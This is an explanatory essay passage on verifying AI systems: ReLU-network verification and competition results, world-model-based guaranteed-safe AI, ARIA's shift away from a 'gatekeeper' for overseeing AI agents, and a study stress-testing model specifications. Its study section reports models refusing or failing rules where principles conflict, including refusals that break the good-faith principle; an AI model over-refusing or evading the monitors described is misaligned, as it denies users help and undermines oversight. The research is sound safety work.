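Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ such patterns, about $10^{90}$. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is in general as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

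The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find values of true and false that satisfy all of them. Each input of the network stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is then 1 if the example condition fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for each input $x$, which is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. A tool that could quickly decide whether any set of inputs makes all these quantities zero could quickly solve any 3-SAT problem.

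The result concerns the worst case, and many real cases are easier. The competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools gave the right answer for all of them.

### From aircraft to images

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One of the ten properties from 2017 is that the network must not report that the way is clear if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The ten properties require 186 checks because the first four apply to every network. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found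 violations in the other 47, each with a specific input that engineers can examine.

The table shows how the winning tool did on four sets of networks. A check counts as settled if the tool proved the property or found a violation.

| Networks | Weights in each | Inputs covered | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Regions around groups of similar sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
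| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to every pixel | 123 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but their attention layers multiply activations together, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate. But the success rates aren't directly comparable, because the transformer test excludes cases that a basic method could prove.

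Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but Ladner and colleagues warn that the test contains almost no cases with a known violation, so it might not expose a tool that reports proofs wrongly. ACT had ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples elsewhere, and the winner had one. A proof about a network is only as reliable as the software that produced it, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

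That would be especially useful now that AI systems can write such tools. Over two months, two researchers used Claude Code to build Vibecheck, which came second. It settled 3,108 checks, compared with the winner's 3,164, and had no incorrect results.

### Sentences are harder to enclose

A region of small changes is easy to define for an image, but language has no obvious equivalent. The competition included sentence classifiers, one of which concerns questions to medical chatbots and is close to what the health website might use as a filter. To define a region for each sentence, the researchers generated variants that should keep its meaning, used another network to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The task was to prove that the classifier gives the same correct answer everywhere in the box.

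Leading tools proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found violations in the other 662. But a violating point might not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and even when a box is proved safe, a parent's wording might fall outside it. The results also depend on the much larger network that converts sentences into numbers, which the tools did not check.

No one can check a language model by trying every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. Yet *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that sees only a model's outputs may, in the worst case, have to try every prompt. The paper concludes that verification needs sets of prompts with a structure a proof can use, such as all strings that follow a certain pattern. It also considers limiting how fast a model's output can change with its input,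 but argues that this would prevent the sharp changes of attention that models need. For example, adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that should sometimes reverse the answer.

Researchers have begun to certify properties of real language models, but only old or small ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies claims about attention heads across neighbourhoods of an input, using BERT-tiny and models on the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. On BERT-tiny, neighbourhoods fitted to sets of paraphrases showed differences between heads that simple balls around the input couldn't reveal. This is useful progress on defining regions for language, but it is far from proving that a chatbot never gives a dose.

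### Proving what happens in the world

A proof that the pump gives at most 1 unit an hour doesn't show that the patient is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a way to prove claims about a system's effects. The method requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

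Suppose the world model says that half the drug leaves the patient's blood every hour, and the specification says that the level $L$ must stay at or below 2. After an hour the level is

$$L' = 0.5L + y.$$

Bound propagation has shown that $y$ is at most 1. If $L$ is at most 2, the new level is therefore at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A patient whose level starts at or below the limit stays at or below it however long the pump runs. The bound on $y$ is the only fact about the network that this argument uses, even if the network has thousands of neurons.

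Many systems are too uncertain for such a simple limit. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme she directs, suggests comparing the probability of harm with what would happen if the system did nothing. In symbols, one such specification would be

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{system acts}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{system does nothing}) + \epsilon,$$

where the world model supplies both probabilities and $\epsilon$ is the extra risk that people are willing to accept.

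The main criticism concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, and that nobody will soon be able to describe the physical world in enough detail for strong guarantees. The pump's guarantee could fail for a patient whose weak kidneys clear only a quarter of the drug each hour. If the level is 2 and the pump gives 1 unit, the level rises to 0.75 × 2 + 1, or 2.5, although every step of the proof is still correct.

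Supporters can reply that the guarantee always depended on the model, and that the model can allow for uncertainty. Ammann's plan includes uncertainty that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to. For the pump, the world model could allow any clearance between a quarter and a half. The pump could then give no more than 0.5 units an hour to keep the level at or below 2, so patients with healthy kidneys might get less of the drug than they need. The plan also includes monitors that check whether observations fit the model, and backup controllers that can take over. A monitor that measured a level of 2.5 would detect a problem, but only after the limit had been broken.

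The reply is persuasive for pumps and power grids, where engineers already have good models and can measure what happens, but much weaker for a chatbot. The health website's world model would have to predict whether a parent reads an answer correctly, what else the child has taken, and whether the parent would otherwise have called a doctor. Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that control theory can help even where a system is hard to formalise, and that bounds that hold with high probability may be more practical for language models than absolute guarantees. Such bounds still depend on a model of how people behave.

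### What happened to the gatekeeper

ARIA, a UK government research agency, has changed the direction of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, the largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA originally planned to combine world models and proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It also planned to fund specialised machine learning and demonstrations in physical systems.

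In an interview published in November 2025, the programme's director, Dalrymple, said he had stopped the machine-learning part because he now expected many of the capabilities it was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). Ammann, who later took over as director, adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

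Ammann's new plan mostly aims to verify what AI systems produce, especially software, instead of requiring a gatekeeper for powerful AI systems themselves. This is more realistic because a program has an exact meaning that a proof can refer to. She cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood expert attacks on real systems using it, including a helicopter with people on board. But she also acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and check. If a specification for a dosing program gives the wrong limit for infants, a proof that the program meets it won't reveal the mistake.

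### Rules for conduct

Companies write the specifications for general-purpose chatbots in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out rules and principles, with examples of good and bad answers. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining the values its models should have, with a few strict prohibitions. Both documents apply to almost anything a user might ask, so they cover far more than any formal specification could, but they also leave a lot to interpretation.

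Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations in which the principles give no clear answer. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversations, and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a manager about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut costs by 50%. They also made versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the two values, which brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

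Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each value, a model scored every answer from 0, strongly against it, to 6, strongly for it. If $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ for value $v$, the disagreement about a request is

$$D = \max_{v} \text{SD}(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v),$$

where SD is the standard deviation. If six models score 6 and the other six score 3, for example, $D$ is 1.5, the threshold that the researchers used for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests caused substantial disagreement among most of the models.

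The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed specification publicly available at the time. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. All five answers failed on 1.1% of random requests from the collection and on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most.

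Zhang and colleagues found cases where five quite different answers all broke the rules, so there may be no answer that follows them. Under the Model Spec, models should assume users have good intentions but avoid helping with harm. When a request could serve either research or harm, and the specification doesn't list the risk, refusing can break the first principle and answering can break the second.

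They also found gaps in the specification. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all these answers, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

The judges often disagreed with each other too. On average, two of them gave the same verdict 72% of the time, but if each had flagged 40% of answers at random, which was roughly their average rate, they would have agreed 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

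$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42.$$

In one case, judges disagreed about an example of how a bank might assess loans. One accepted it as education, and another called it financial advice that lacked the necessary disclaimer. The same problem would arise on the health website in deciding when information about a medicine becomes medical advice.

The requests were designed to be difficult, so the figures don't measure how often chatbots break their rules in ordinary use. When five models fail together, the cause may be a shared fault in their training rather than in the specification. The judges agree only moderately, so some of the failures are probably misjudged. The examples are stronger evidence than the percentages, since anyone can read the principles and see that they conflict.

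*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or are underspecified, annotators and training algorithms end up settling which ones prevail during training. These choices also determine how the model behaves, but few people outside the company can see them, even if the company publishes its specification.

In newer measurements, compliance with narrower rules has improved. Training on rules that a short program could check made OpenAI's models better at ranking instructions, which is part of the Model Spec. The models have also become better at staying within scope, but exceeding scope is only one kind of misconduct. Neither result shows how well a model handles a conflict between two vague principles.

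### Exactness and range

In these cases, rules that can be stated more exactly cover less of what people care about. A grammar can guarantee that an answer contains no digits, but not that the answer is safe. Verification can guarantee what the pump gives. With a world model, it can also guarantee the drug level in a patient, but only if the patient fits that model. The Model Spec covers honesty, respect and good judgement, but its readers sometimes disagree about whether an answer complies.

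Some exact rules do prevent a wide range of harmful actions. Cutting off a model's internet access prevents many kinds of harm without anyone having to list them, and CaMeL's permission checks work in a similar way. The health website could let its chatbot choose only from 200 answers that a pharmacist has approved, which would rule out a calculated dose for any question in any language. These rules can be both exact and broad because they block good actions along with bad ones. A chatbot limited to 200 answers can't help a parent whose question needs a different one. Exact rules can therefore cover a lot, but they have trouble separating wanted from unwanted behaviour when the difference depends on meaning or circumstances.

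Mathematics is a better exception, because an exact rule can separate good proofs from bad ones without losing anything useful. A small program can check any proof written in a formal language, however long or original, and accept it only if every step is valid. Some software, such as seL4, comes close to this. Proofs can be checked this way because mathematicians have defined exactly what a valid proof is, whereas nobody has an equally exact definition of good medical information. Even a valid proof can establish the wrong theorem if someone has stated the theorem badly.

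Vague wording doesn't guarantee wide coverage either, as the gaps in the Model Spec show. When people keep disagreeing about an ordinary-language rule, its writers can sometimes replace part of it with an exact one. The health website could define a personal dose as any amount given in reply to a message that mentions someone's age or weight. A program could enforce most of that, but it would block a harmless quotation from the package whenever a parent mentioned that the child was four, and it would miss a dose given to a parent who wrote "my toddler" instead.
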